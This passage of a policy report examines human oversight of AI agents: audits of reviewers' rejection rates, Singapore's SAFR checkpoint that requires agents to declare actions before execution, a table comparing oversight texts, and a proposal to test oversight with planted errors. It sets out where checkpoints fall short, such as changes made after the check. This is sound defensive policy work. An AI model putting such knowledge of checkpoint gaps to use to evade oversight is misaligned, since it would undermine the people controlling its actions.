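IMDA recommends regular audits of the human reviewers as well as the software. Its suggested measures include how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without considering them.

These measures are easy to collect and can reveal a sudden change, but they don't show whether a reviewer does the job well. EDPS cites an audit in Spain that found police officers followed a domestic violence risk system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with the rejection rates of Claude Code users, that figure alone doesn't show whether the officers noticed when a recommendation was wrong.

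To find out whether human oversight works, an auditor needs cases with known answers. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well people detect, limit and correct errors, and for regular external audits. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations test their oversight empirically and publish the results. Publishing would let others question a weak test, though a company might then choose easy cases to get a good score.

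### A checkpoint for agents in finance

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a separate framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology companies because agents can act too quickly for people to intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026).

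SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), an action should go ahead only after the agent has declared it and the system has confirmed its authorisation and assessed it. The institution also keeps records so that it can review and repair cases where the outcome differs from what it intended.

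If the shop's agent used such a checkpoint, it would have to declare a 60-dollar refund to the original card before sending it. The checkpoint could block a refund to a different card. It could not detect the payment service turning the refund into store credit, because that happens after the check. But the record would show what the agent had meant to do, which the shop could compare with the ledger.

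SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future rules will contain. A bank doesn't break any rule by ignoring it, but other laws still apply to the bank's payments.

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Controls must exist, and the provider must verify them, but with no set catch rate. The deployer must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise |
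| EN 18229-1 | No, and still a draft in February 2026 | Planned guidance on putting the Act's oversight duties into practice |
| *ISO/IEC TS 8200* | No | Ways to observe the system and transfer control, and to verify that both work |
| IMDA's framework | No | Controls, tests that they work, audits of reviewers, and monitoring of the agent after launch |
| SAFR | No | A check before every action, and records for cases where the outcome differs from the intention |

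### The case for flexible rules

There are good reasons not to prescribe one oversight arrangement for everybody. Article 14(3) already ties oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and the EDPS argues that no single model suits every case. Langer and colleagues say that people overseeing self-driving vehicles need to stay alert for long periods, while those overseeing hiring may need training in ethical judgement, so a rule that suits one job could be useless in the other.

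In The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that agents act much faster than people can change the rules that govern them. He wants banks to revisit their checkpoints as agents take on new tasks, and to collect evidence on which ones catch serious problems and which only add delay. A checkpoint that rarely stops anything may still be needed for accountability, but the bank should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. Guidance can also change quickly. IMDA revised its framework within about four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies.

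Langer and colleagues warn, however, that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and a company could describe whatever it did as the best available option. Vague rules are also hard on small businesses, which may not have staff to work out what the law requires. Some may decide not to use AI, even where it would be safe.

Companies can also ignore voluntary guidance. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They argue that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable when they don't.

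A reasonable compromise would be to let organisations choose their controls but require them all to measure the results the same way. The shop could use approval buttons, an automatic reviewer or both, provided that it reported how many planted errors they caught, how many valid refunds they stopped and how long real errors went unnoticed. The pass mark could be higher for hospitals than for shops. The regulator or an independent auditor would have to choose at least some of the planted errors, to stop companies from planting only easy ones.
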